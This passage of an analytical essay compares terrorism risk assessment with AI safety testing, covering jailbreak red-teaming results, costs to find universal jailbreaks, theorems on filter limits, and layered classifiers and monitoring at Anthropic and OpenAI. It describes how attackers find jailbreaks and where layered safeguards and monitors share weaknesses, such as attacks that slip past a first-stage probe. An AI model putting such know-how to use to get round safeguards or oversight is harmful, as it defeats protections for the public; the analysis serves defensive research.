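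### The defence of attack probabilities

In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) denied that it had ignored the attacker's intelligence. It said the intelligence analysts who supplied the estimates had considered what attackers wanted and how they made decisions, so the estimates already reflected it. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had argued at a meeting in February 2007 that estimates could do this. DHS also said that a simpler parallel analysis confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the ranking.

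In a 2010 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Barry Ezell and colleagues argued more generally that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between an attack and a natural or engineering hazard. They considered expected loss a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Expected loss is the probability of an attack, multiplied by the probability that it succeeds and by the harm if it does.

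They are right that one can put a probability on a human choice. An expert might well forecast that 90 per cent of attacks will go to entry A. But that forecast assumes the defences of the day, and the defender wants to know what will happen after a repair. Wyss points out that such a model can represent attackers who give up or switch targets only if the analysts ask the experts for new probabilities. So the DHS estimates might have described the risk in 2006 reasonably well and still been a poor guide to spending, which was their purpose. The two DHS analyses agreed, but two rankings made for the same defences can agree and both be wrong once the defences change.

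Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply directly to Ezell and colleagues. In one example from Brown, who had served on the review committee, and Cox, an attacker has read the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably will not work. The attacker therefore chooses the middle one, and the attacks ranked most likely never happen. Another attacker might trust the ranking and try whichever attack it puts first, so even a random ranking would come true.

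Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who can carry out one attack, either A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or B, with a 60 per cent chance. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which reduces its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which reduces deaths to 200,000 for either. Since B is more likely to succeed, the obvious plan is to protect heavily against B.

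Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. It will work six times in ten, and the attacker will then use it. Otherwise the attacker will use A. Defending heavily against B saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting the defence saves 576,000. The defender's original estimates were correct, but the obvious plan left out what the attacker could learn before choosing. Someone attacking an AI model can often find out with little effort whether a prompt works, by trying it.

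Brown and Cox also suggest that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can check both plans, since an attacker who learns that neither will work does not attack. Checking does reduce the number of attempts, but it increases the number of successes. An attacker who can check neither plan uses B and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. One who can check both succeeds whenever at least one of them would work, which is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4, or 72 per cent of the time. A fall in the number of attempts may therefore only mean that attackers have become better at testing.

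They are also very pessimistic about expert forecasts, citing research in which experts did slightly worse than random guessing at predicting what other countries and leaders would do. Later evidence is more encouraging. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) cites forecasting contests in which some people without special training forecast consistently well and often beat intelligence experts with access to secret information. But a forecaster with a good record still has to make a new forecast when the defence changes.

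### Treating the attacker as a decision maker

The committee proposed modeling the attacker's actions as choices instead of assigning them probabilities. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the review, explains how to convert the DHS tree. At each of the attacker's decisions, the computer takes the branch with the greatest expected damage from that point on. Only events that the attacker does not control still have probabilities.

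A second proposal had three steps. The defender invests in protection, the attacker sees it and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever the investment paid for. If d is the defence, a the attack and m the response, the defender looks for

min over d of max over a of [damage(d, a) − max over m of mitigation(d, a, m)].

For each affordable defence, the defender works out which attack would do the most damage even after the best response, then picks the defence that keeps this damage lowest. With the two entries, this means repairing B. The defender doesn't have to guess how often attackers will choose each entry.

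Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, developed the approach further with Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley in a 2010 paper. According to Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009), Parnell said that treating an opponent's decisions as uncertain hazards can change how risks are ranked and may underestimate them.

DHS objected that this amounts to planning for the worst case. The model assumes an attacker who knows which early choices will lead to the most harm, and DHS noted that the US government, with far better models, cannot always predict that itself. A realistic version would need data on what attackers believe about the consequences, and DHS said that no such data existed. The committee acknowledged that its three-step model was very conservative, and added that the defender will do better than the model predicts if attackers aim for something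 other than the greatest damage. The result is therefore an upper limit on expected damage rather than a forecast, provided that the defender has thought of the worst attack.

In the two-entry example, planning for a cleverer attacker than one actually faces adds little risk. Repairing B instead of A adds 0.4 percentage points if everyone keeps to past habits, while repairing A instead of B adds 4 points if everyone picks the weaker entry. Suppose a share q of attacks comes from people who pick the weaker entry and the rest follow past habits. Repairing A leaves a risk, in per cent, of 0.5(1 − q) + 5q, and repairing B leaves 0.9(1 − q) + q. These are equal when q is 1/11, so B is the better repair when more than one attack in eleven comes from people who pick the weaker entry. DHS may be right that most attackers do not know the best attack, but here a small minority is enough to change the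 decision. That minority can also grow quickly if those who find the weak entry tell others about it.

Different numbers would give a different answer, and a defender who prepares only for the worst attacker can waste a lot of money. Some analysts therefore look for a middle way. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, kept a probability of attack but let it shift as the defender invests in security. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) describes adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender simulates the attacker's decision many times, varying the attacker's aims and knowledge to reflect uncertainty about them. The simulations give a probability for each attack, and the defender chooses the best defence against those probabilities. This method meets the committee's demand that the probability be an output,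 but it takes a lot of computing and still depends on the defender's assumptions about the attacker.

### What survives without attack probabilities

Much of the engineering method works without guessing what the attacker will choose. Parnell, Smith and Moxley still recommend probabilistic analysis for the attacker's capabilities, the target's vulnerabilities and the possible harm. In the two-entry example, the failure rates of 1 and 5 per cent remain useful even though the 90 and 10 per cent figures do not.

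Even a failure rate has to come with a description of the attacker. Brown and Cox show this with invented records of two kinds of attack by two groups:

| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both groups together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with attack B as with attack A. In the bottom row, A seems to succeed four times as often as B, but only because the elite group nearly always used A. A defender who has only that row would strengthen the protection against A, and if both groups then moved to B, their success rates would roughly double. A developer who counts successful jailbreaks could make the same mistake by pooling casual users with experts.

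The cost of an attack also remains a usable measure, because it depends largely on the target and not on anyone's intentions. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success at entry A and a 5 per cent chance at entry B, an attacker needs on average 100 attempts at A or 20 at B. If an attempt at B costs ten times as much as one at A, a success through B costs twice as much as one through A, and an attacker who wants to spend less will prefer A even though it is better protected. For an AI model, the equivalent measure might be the hours a red team needs to find a working jailbreak.

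Wyss proposes ranking attacks by difficulty and harm, without estimating the probability of attack. Difficulty includes the number of people an attack takes, their training, the tools, and any help from insiders. It changes more slowly than the likelihood of attack, which can change overnight when a new group appears or a nearby target improves its security. The defender starts with attacks that are both easy and very harmful, because making other attacks harder may achieve nothing while those remain.

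A limit on harm is useful against every attacker. If a successful attack can cost at most $100,000, the expected loss from one attempt in the two-entry example is at most $5,000 whichever entry the attacker picks, and halving the limit halves that figure. Like an aircraft's limit load, the limit is a fixed value to design for, but the designer has to enforce it, whereas limit load relies on larger loads being rare. DHS's results could not show the benefit of such limits because DHS scaled all the risks to sum to 1. The committee observed that cutting the expected deaths from every threat to a third of their original level would not have changed any of those figures.

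### When past attacks are a good guide

Past frequencies are still useful against opportunists, who reuse known methods and do not study the defence. If most attempts on a model copy a few published jailbreaks, the developer can stop most attempts by repairing those, without modelling the attacker. In the two-entry example, repairing A is the right choice as long as fewer than one attack in eleven comes from someone who picks the weaker entry. Models of a calculating attacker may also fit opportunists badly. The National Academies warn that the usual assumption of consistent aims suits states and organised groups better than it suits lone attackers, who may choose targets opportunistically or for reasons of their own.

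The data must also be recent and the system much the same as when the attacks took place. Wyss accepts probabilities of attack for short-term decisions, when current intelligence points to particular targets and there is time to protect them, but not for investments that must last for years. Attack probabilities are also safer to use where each successful attack does little harm, because the defender can then tolerate being wrong about a few unusual attackers. They don't help with a flaw that nobody has used, because an entry with no past attacks adds nothing to the average, even if its protection would fail every time.

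## Safety testing of deployed models: what a search for jailbreaks can show

A model that nobody has jailbroken may still be vulnerable, and someone has to attack it to find out. A team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models this way, often in partnership with their developers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the team has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

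This is good evidence for assuming a flaw from the first day, and suggests how large a flaw to assume. A developer who doesn't know where the flaw is can still assume the worst one, a universal jailbreak for each dangerous subject that gives the user all the information the model can provide on it. The harm this could do depends on the model's abilities, which developers test separately.

Assuming that a model has a universal jailbreak is much harsher than the Air Force's assumption that a wing has a 3.18 mm surface flaw, because a wing with that flaw still flies. The model has almost no working protection against anyone who knows the jailbreak, at least on the subject it covers. A developer who assumes such a jailbreak exists has to rely on something other than the safeguards it defeats.

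### How much effort a jailbreak takes

AISI measured how long its testers took to get help with biological misuse from two models released six months apart. The first took an expert 10 minutes, using a publicly known vulnerability. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

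Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and some of the difference between them may have little to do with the six months separating them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the team's work, Davies says that some of the latest models at the time took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours, depending on the developer. The subject of the request matters even more. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. AISI also found harmful requests that a model answered without any jailbreak.

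Both sources attribute the improvement to money and effort. Some companies trained their models specifically to resist jailbreaks and added classifiers, often only for biology. In data from a public competition, AISI found that scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness, so a developer cannot count on the next model being safer just because it is more capable.

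### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), a study by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimated the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. The team started from 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. More than 10^8 combinations are valid, so the team drew 1,000 at random and had one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

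The team tried these combinations on flagship models from four developers, using 360 harmful requests divided equally among five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. For each subject, a combination first had to work on half of eight requests, then on half of 24 others, and finally on three quarters of all 72. The team counted the combinations that passed all three tests as universal jailbreaks.

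| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are impressive, but the test left out the attacks most likely to break them. Timm and colleagues fixed every prompt in advance and excluded methods that adjust an attack to the model's replies. Those methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but they cost too much to run at this scale.

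Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, had more success with an automated campaign against Fable 5 and its relative Opus 4.8. He used 7,826 different harmful requests and had three other models check every apparent success. He concluded that even the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". His results are compatible with FAR.AI's because his requests covered ten categories of harm, compared with FAR.AI's five subjects, and a success on one request is a much smaller flaw than a universal jailbreak.

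FAR.AI also turned its techniques into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if its safeguards are reasonable and up to date, so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Several developers already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly, so failing the standard shows that a developer has neglected defences it could have used. Passing shows much less. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

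The Minimal Standard resembles the Air Force's few standard cracks, but cracks can be ranked by size. A wing that can tolerate a 6 mm crack in some spot can also tolerate a 3 mm crack there, so one assumed flaw covers all the smaller ones. Jailbreaks can't be ranked this way, so a model that resists 67 techniques may fail against a 68th that is no more elaborate.

### The newest models

By November 2026, all four developers had released newer models or were about to replace the ones FAR.AI tested. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. The last column below is calculated from Gray Swan's figures, assuming that 50 attempts are independent.

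| Model | Chemical weapons, one attempt | Biological weapons, one attempt | Biological weapons, at least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 96% |

Real attempts are not independent, so someone who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the last column indicates, and someone who keeps trying variations on one bad idea will succeed less often. The result also changes considerably if the developer closes an account after ten suspicious attempts. At 2.9 per cent per attempt, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is about 25 per cent.

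Gray Swan also runs public contests. Among the 24 models in the contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are for single successful attempts, so they cannot be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks. But they show that the newest models still have flaws, and that models differ as widely as they did in AISI's tests.

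### Why nobody can list the flaws

Suppose a model uses 100,000 different tokens. The number of possible prompts of 200 tokens, which is roughly a long paragraph, is

100,000^200 = (10^5)^200 = 10^1000.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible prompts of 200 tokens. Even if only one in 10^900 made sense, 10^100 would remain, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80) and far too many for a search for jailbreaks to test. Models also accept prompts far longer than 200 tokens.

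The number of possible jailbreaks does not by itself make testing uninformative. Aircraft engineers have no list of every possible crack either, but they can rely on tests because similar cracks behave similarly. A test with a 6 mm crack is a good guide to a 5.9 mm crack, and a formula covers the lengths between those tested.

Nobody has a formula like that for text. The homework tutor's developer had no measure of distance between prompts that could predict that asking for a play would work when a direct request had failed. Testers can group prompts by technique, as FAR.AI did, so that testing one prompt gives some information about the others in its group. But the groups are based on attacks that people have already thought of.

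### What filters cannot guarantee

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a developer who cannot list harmful prompts cannot always rely on recognising them on arrival. The proof concerns a filter that reads each prompt and either blocks it or passes it to the model. The filter's designers can try prompts on the model but cannot look inside it. The filter must let through nearly all harmless prompts, which rules out simply blocking everything.

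A theorem about prompt filters shows that, for any source of sufficiently varied harmless prompts, there is a source of harmful prompts and a model that responds to them such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof hides the harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not.

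This depends on three assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- The filter does much less computing than the model. That is realistic for most classifiers, because running a second model as large as the first on every request would be expensive.
- The model is one that Ball and colleagues designed for the proof. It solves hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds in them, and they acknowledge that such behaviour may be contrived.

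In two further results on prompts, the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. These results need weaker cryptographic assumptions and apply even to filters with much more computing time.

Filters on answers do somewhat better. Ball and colleagues accept that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in an answer. Their theorem concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. For any model, they construct a second model and define harm so that the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them apart from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

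Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe, but the theorems show only that no filter using little compute is guaranteed to work for every possible model. They don't show that a filter on Claude Fable 5 must fail, or that an attacker could find the right prompt with reasonable effort. Ball and colleagues defend the contrived model by pointing out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

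The theorems also do not rule out safeguards inside the model. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's internal signals, which its developer can read but the filters in the proof cannot. They say such monitors are often harder to get past than filters that only see text. AISI describes a practical version of the weakness described in the proof, in which a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands a language that the smaller monitoring model does not.

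Filters also block some harmless requests from ordinary users, and a test that counts only jailbreaks gives developers a reason to block too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first.

### What a clean test proves

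Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and the model gives no harmful answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000. The largest rate that would still produce it at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03 per cent.

The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than three in 10,000 such prompts fail. This bound is useful for ordinary users, and the developer can lower it by testing more prompts. To match the Air Force's one in ten million, it would need about 30 million prompts without a failure, which is a lot but possible when software sends them.

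But the result does not apply to a prompt that someone has searched for. If a jailbreak works every time but only one random prompt in 10^12 would hit upon it, the chance that 10,000 random prompts include it is one in a hundred million.

FAR.AI's results show the gap on a smaller scale. The red-teamer combined techniques from the same set of 67 as the random search and did not tailor the combinations to any one model. About 6 per cent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77 per cent of the red-teamer's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8 and 46 per cent.

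The figure of over $14,000 comes from the same calculation. With no success in 1,000 random combinations, the share that works is probably below 0.3 per cent, so someone drawing at random would have to try more than 300 on average to find one. But if even 0.1 per cent of the 10^8 combinations of FAR.AI's techniques worked, Fable 5 would have 100,000 universal jailbreaks, and a random search of 1,000 would still miss them all about 37 per cent of the time. Timm and colleagues are 95 per cent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but that holds only for the average cost of a random search. A lucky attacker could spend less, and so could a skilled one, who would not search at random.

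### Red teaming as inspection

Aircraft inspection methods have a probability of detection, which researchers measure on specimens with known cracks. FAR.AI tested its automated graders in a similar way. Five of its red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. After a second review of the disagreements, FAR.AI found that the graders had missed 23.6 per cent of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33 per cent of those in biology.

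The grader's misses are a serious problem for the biology results. A combination that worked on every biology request would score about 67 per cent on average, below the 75 per cent needed to count as universal. If the misses fell at random over the 72 requests, it would pass less than one time in ten. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Weak grading could be part of the reason but is unlikely to be all of it, since the expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues acknowledge the misses but argue that they do not change the comparison between models.

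Nobody knows how often the graders miss successful jailbreaks of the best-defended models. The 600 answers included 200 from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none of those 200 turned out to be a successful jailbreak, so the graders had none to detect.

The inspection also depends on the red team, because graders never see a jailbreak that nobody tries. To measure how much the red team misses, a developer could plant known flaws in a model and count how many the team finds. But the planted flaws would have to resemble the undiscovered ones, and nobody knows what those look like. AISI's perfect record shows that its team can find a flaw in any model, but not what share of a model's flaws it finds.

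In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release, and researchers often share one access point with a cap on its use. Even good test results can go out of date quickly. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, reports that models' scores on the group's BioTIER test change from one day to the next, which is evidence that developers are altering their safeguards.

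The F-111's proof test seems a better, though imperfect, comparison for red teaming because it does not require anyone to see the flaw. The proof load strained every crack in the loaded structure at once, while a prompt tests only the model's response to that prompt. After 10,000 refusals, a red team has learned about those prompts and whatever it can reasonably infer about similar ones.

Later attackers can also put in more effort than the red team did. Suppose an expert needs seven hours on average to find a jailbreak, with the same chance of success in every hour, and an amateur is a hundredth as productive. A thousand amateurs who each spend one hour do the work of ten expert hours. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − e^(−10/7), or 76 per cent, and that person can share the jailbreak with the others. Davies adds that attackers improve too, and that his own team has come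 up with more sophisticated attacks whenever developers have made progress.

### How much confidence testing can earn

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who have experience with systems such as aircraft flight control, consider red teaming weak evidence of safety. Developers have to test a trained model from the outside because nobody understands in detail how it works, and *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* says that random testing, red teaming and similar methods deliver "very low confidence". A critical system may need confidence orders of magnitude greater than an everyday one, and Bloomfield and Rushby think this takes a different kind of engineering, not more of the same testing.

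Bloomfield and Rushby give a failure rate below 10^-9 per hour as one example of a safety requirement. By the calculation above, proving that through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aviation relies instead on a detailed understanding of the software, backed by reviews, analysis and tests. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft has had an accident because this checking failed. They trace software-related accidents to wrong requirements, such as those behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

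One proposal for AI is to put a guard around the model, a simpler component that checks its behaviour and that engineers can verify thoroughly. This works where an answer is hard to produce but easy to check. A classifier does the checking, but it is also a trained model, so its developer has the same trouble showing that it works. Another proposal is to borrow the design-basis threat from the nuclear industry, meaning a justified worst case that the system must withstand. For AI, it may be difficult to list enough of these worst cases.

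Developers can use red teaming to measure how much time and effort a jailbreak takes, without claiming that none exists. Like estimating how hard a terrorist attack would be, this doesn't require guessing what attackers want. It also gives developers a measure to improve. Raising the time needed from 10 minutes to seven hours keeps out many casual attackers, and AISI argues that such delays give society time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes easily and widely available.

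Davies calls time to break a "pretty rough metric". *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, reports that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them. FAR.AI's cost figures change a good deal with the assumed attacker. An attacker who screens each combination on eight requests before testing it fully would typically spend $164 on Grok 4.5 and $393 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with $925 and $3,300 without the screening.

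Grok 4.5 was cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, and the other two models always cost far more to break than either. The ranking of subjects by cost is less stable. By the simple average, cyberattacks were the cheapest subject on Grok 4.5, at $24 per universal jailbreak. But for the attacker who screens first, and after a correction for near-duplicates, cyberattacks were the most expensive of the four subjects in which the model broke, at $206. A developer could reasonably use these costs to compare whole models, but should hesitate to use them to decide which subject to protect next.

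Cost to break also measures only the cost of finding a jailbreak the first time. If a thousand people share a jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find, it costs them $14.20 each. Attackers can choose among models, so someone who needs help that both Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 could give will pay the $58 to break Grok 4.5, however much Anthropic spends on safeguards.

A successful attack puts an upper limit on the time or money needed to break a model. AISI's attack shows that an expert can do it in seven hours, but someone with a better idea might need only one. Engineers set inspection intervals using a lower limit, the shortest time a crack could take to become critical. Red teaming cannot supply a lower limit, so a developer has no basis for calculating how long a model that passed its last test will stay safe. A cheap successful attack is much firmer evidence, because once a red team has broken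 a model for $58, the developer needs no further testing to know that its safeguards are too weak.

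## Layered safeguards on Claude models: whether the layers fail together

A developer who cannot show that any one safeguard will hold can put several around the model, so an attack has to get past all of them. Like an aircraft's redundant load paths, these layers help only if one still works when another has failed. At Lusaka, the spare chord could not carry the load. On the Aloha aircraft, the same moisture had loosened both the joint and the straps meant to stop its cracks.

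### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for them from a "constitution", a written set of rules. In an earlier version, one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer, but neither read the two together. Red-teamers got through with exchanges in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage replacement that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5.

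The first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a harm score from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

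The second stage is a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by further training a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It reads the whole exchange as text. The two stages work together like this:

1. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer, the probe scores each token. The system averages the recent scores, so that one odd word does not stop the answer.
2. As long as the average stays below a threshold, the answer continues and the second classifier does not read it.
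3. If the average passes the threshold, the system sends the exchange to the second classifier. In a trial on real traffic, this happened to about 5.5 per cent of exchanges.
4. The system combines the two scores and blocks the rest of the answer if the result is too high.

The combined score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Each z is a log-odds score, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability of harm. If the probe's score is 3 (95 per cent) and the classifier's is −1 (27 per cent), the combined score is 1.2 (77 per cent), so a strongly positive score from one can outweigh a mildly negative score from the other.

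Training the probe required a special method because Anthropic's labels cover whole exchanges, while the probe has to score unfinished ones. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may start with the same harmless words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 per cent on them. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could score a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty.

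The two stages are less redundant than they look, because an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the second classifier. If the probe failed to pass on 2 per cent of attacks, those would get through even if the second classifier were perfect. Anthropic can lower the probe's threshold to pass on more exchanges, but running the second classifier more often costs more.

### Cost, refusals and red teaming

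Cunningham and colleagues compared the final system with three others: the earlier version, a single classifier that read the whole exchange, and a cascade of two such classifiers without a probe. For each system, red-teamers tried to find one jailbreak that worked on eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

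| System | Computing cost | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cost saving is clear. The final system also refused only one exchange in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably correct, so wrongful refusals must be even rarer. But they may affect some kinds of request more than others. In a separate comparison, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

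The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the final system were no more robust than the earliest one, red-teamers would find an average of about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. They would still find one or none about 12 per cent of the time, even on the generous assumption that attempts are independent. The bounties and questions also changed between some of the tests.

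In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, red-teamers found no jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. The bounty programme had also found none for the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. In 2026 automated search also got past classifiers that Anthropic had deployed, according to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

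Claude's own refusal training is another layer, but it may add little protection once an attacker has beaten the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues tested some of the systems on different Claude models, and they justify the comparison by citing earlier work in which the classifiers mostly determined how robust the whole system was.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI applies different safeguards to a model during research, use by employees and public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, calls this "defense in depth". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

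During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access, in isolated computing environments behind network barriers. It tests the barriers by having teams of its own models try to escape. Monitors track everything its most capable research models do. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A separate control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If that control system becomes unavailable, the most capable models' output also stops. This is good design because those models don't keep running without the safeguard when it fails.

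Before giving employees a model that can access the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, it runs further tests, examines alerts from internal use and has outsiders test the protections against misuse.

Many of these layers guard against misbehaviour by the model, not against jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system from 2025 that guards against misuse by users and also works in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks whether an exchange concerns a dangerous subject such as biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute examines the exchange. Like Anthropic's probe, the first classifier can let an attack through by itself.

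### The arithmetic of redundancy

Three layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks, independently of one another, together miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's misses have a cause that defeats all three layers. Those attacks make up 2 per cent of all attacks. Each layer misses another 8 per cent for reasons of its own, but all three rarely miss the same attack this way, so this adds only about 0.05 per cent. Together the layers miss about 2.05 per cent, roughly twenty times as much as independent layers would.

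| Layers, each missing 10% | Share of misses with a common cause | Attacks that pass every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 0.1% |
| Three | A tenth | 1.07% |
| Three | A fifth | 2.05% |
| Four | A fifth | 2.00% |
| Any number | All | 10% |

Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness barely helps. Halving the misses specific to each of the three layers only lowers the total from 2.05 to 2.01 per cent, while halving the shared misses cuts it almost in half. A developer who measures each layer separately cannot tell these cases apart, because every layer in the table misses 10 per cent.

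The table also assumes a fixed mix of attacks, but for an attacker who has found the shared weakness, the 2 per cent rises to close to 100 per cent.

Engineers have known for decades that it is hard to make components fail independently, though it is easy to assume they do. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two US universities write 27 programs to the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem, without working together. They ran every program on a million inputs. Most programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than independent faults would explain. Different students had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

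### Measuring whether safeguards fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) made the best direct measurement so far of whether AI safeguards fail together, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, fairly easily jailbroken open model, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. One automated search assembled prompts from stock sentences and kept the most successful. Another used a language model to rewrite the request after each reply, but made only about a thirtieth as many tries. The attacks adapted to the safeguard they faced.

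| Safeguard | How it works | Success of first search | Success of second search | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable strings of text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks odd-looking tokens, without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | Reads activations near the model's input | 75% | 21% | 15% |
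| Middle probe | Reads activations halfway through | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds a standing instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
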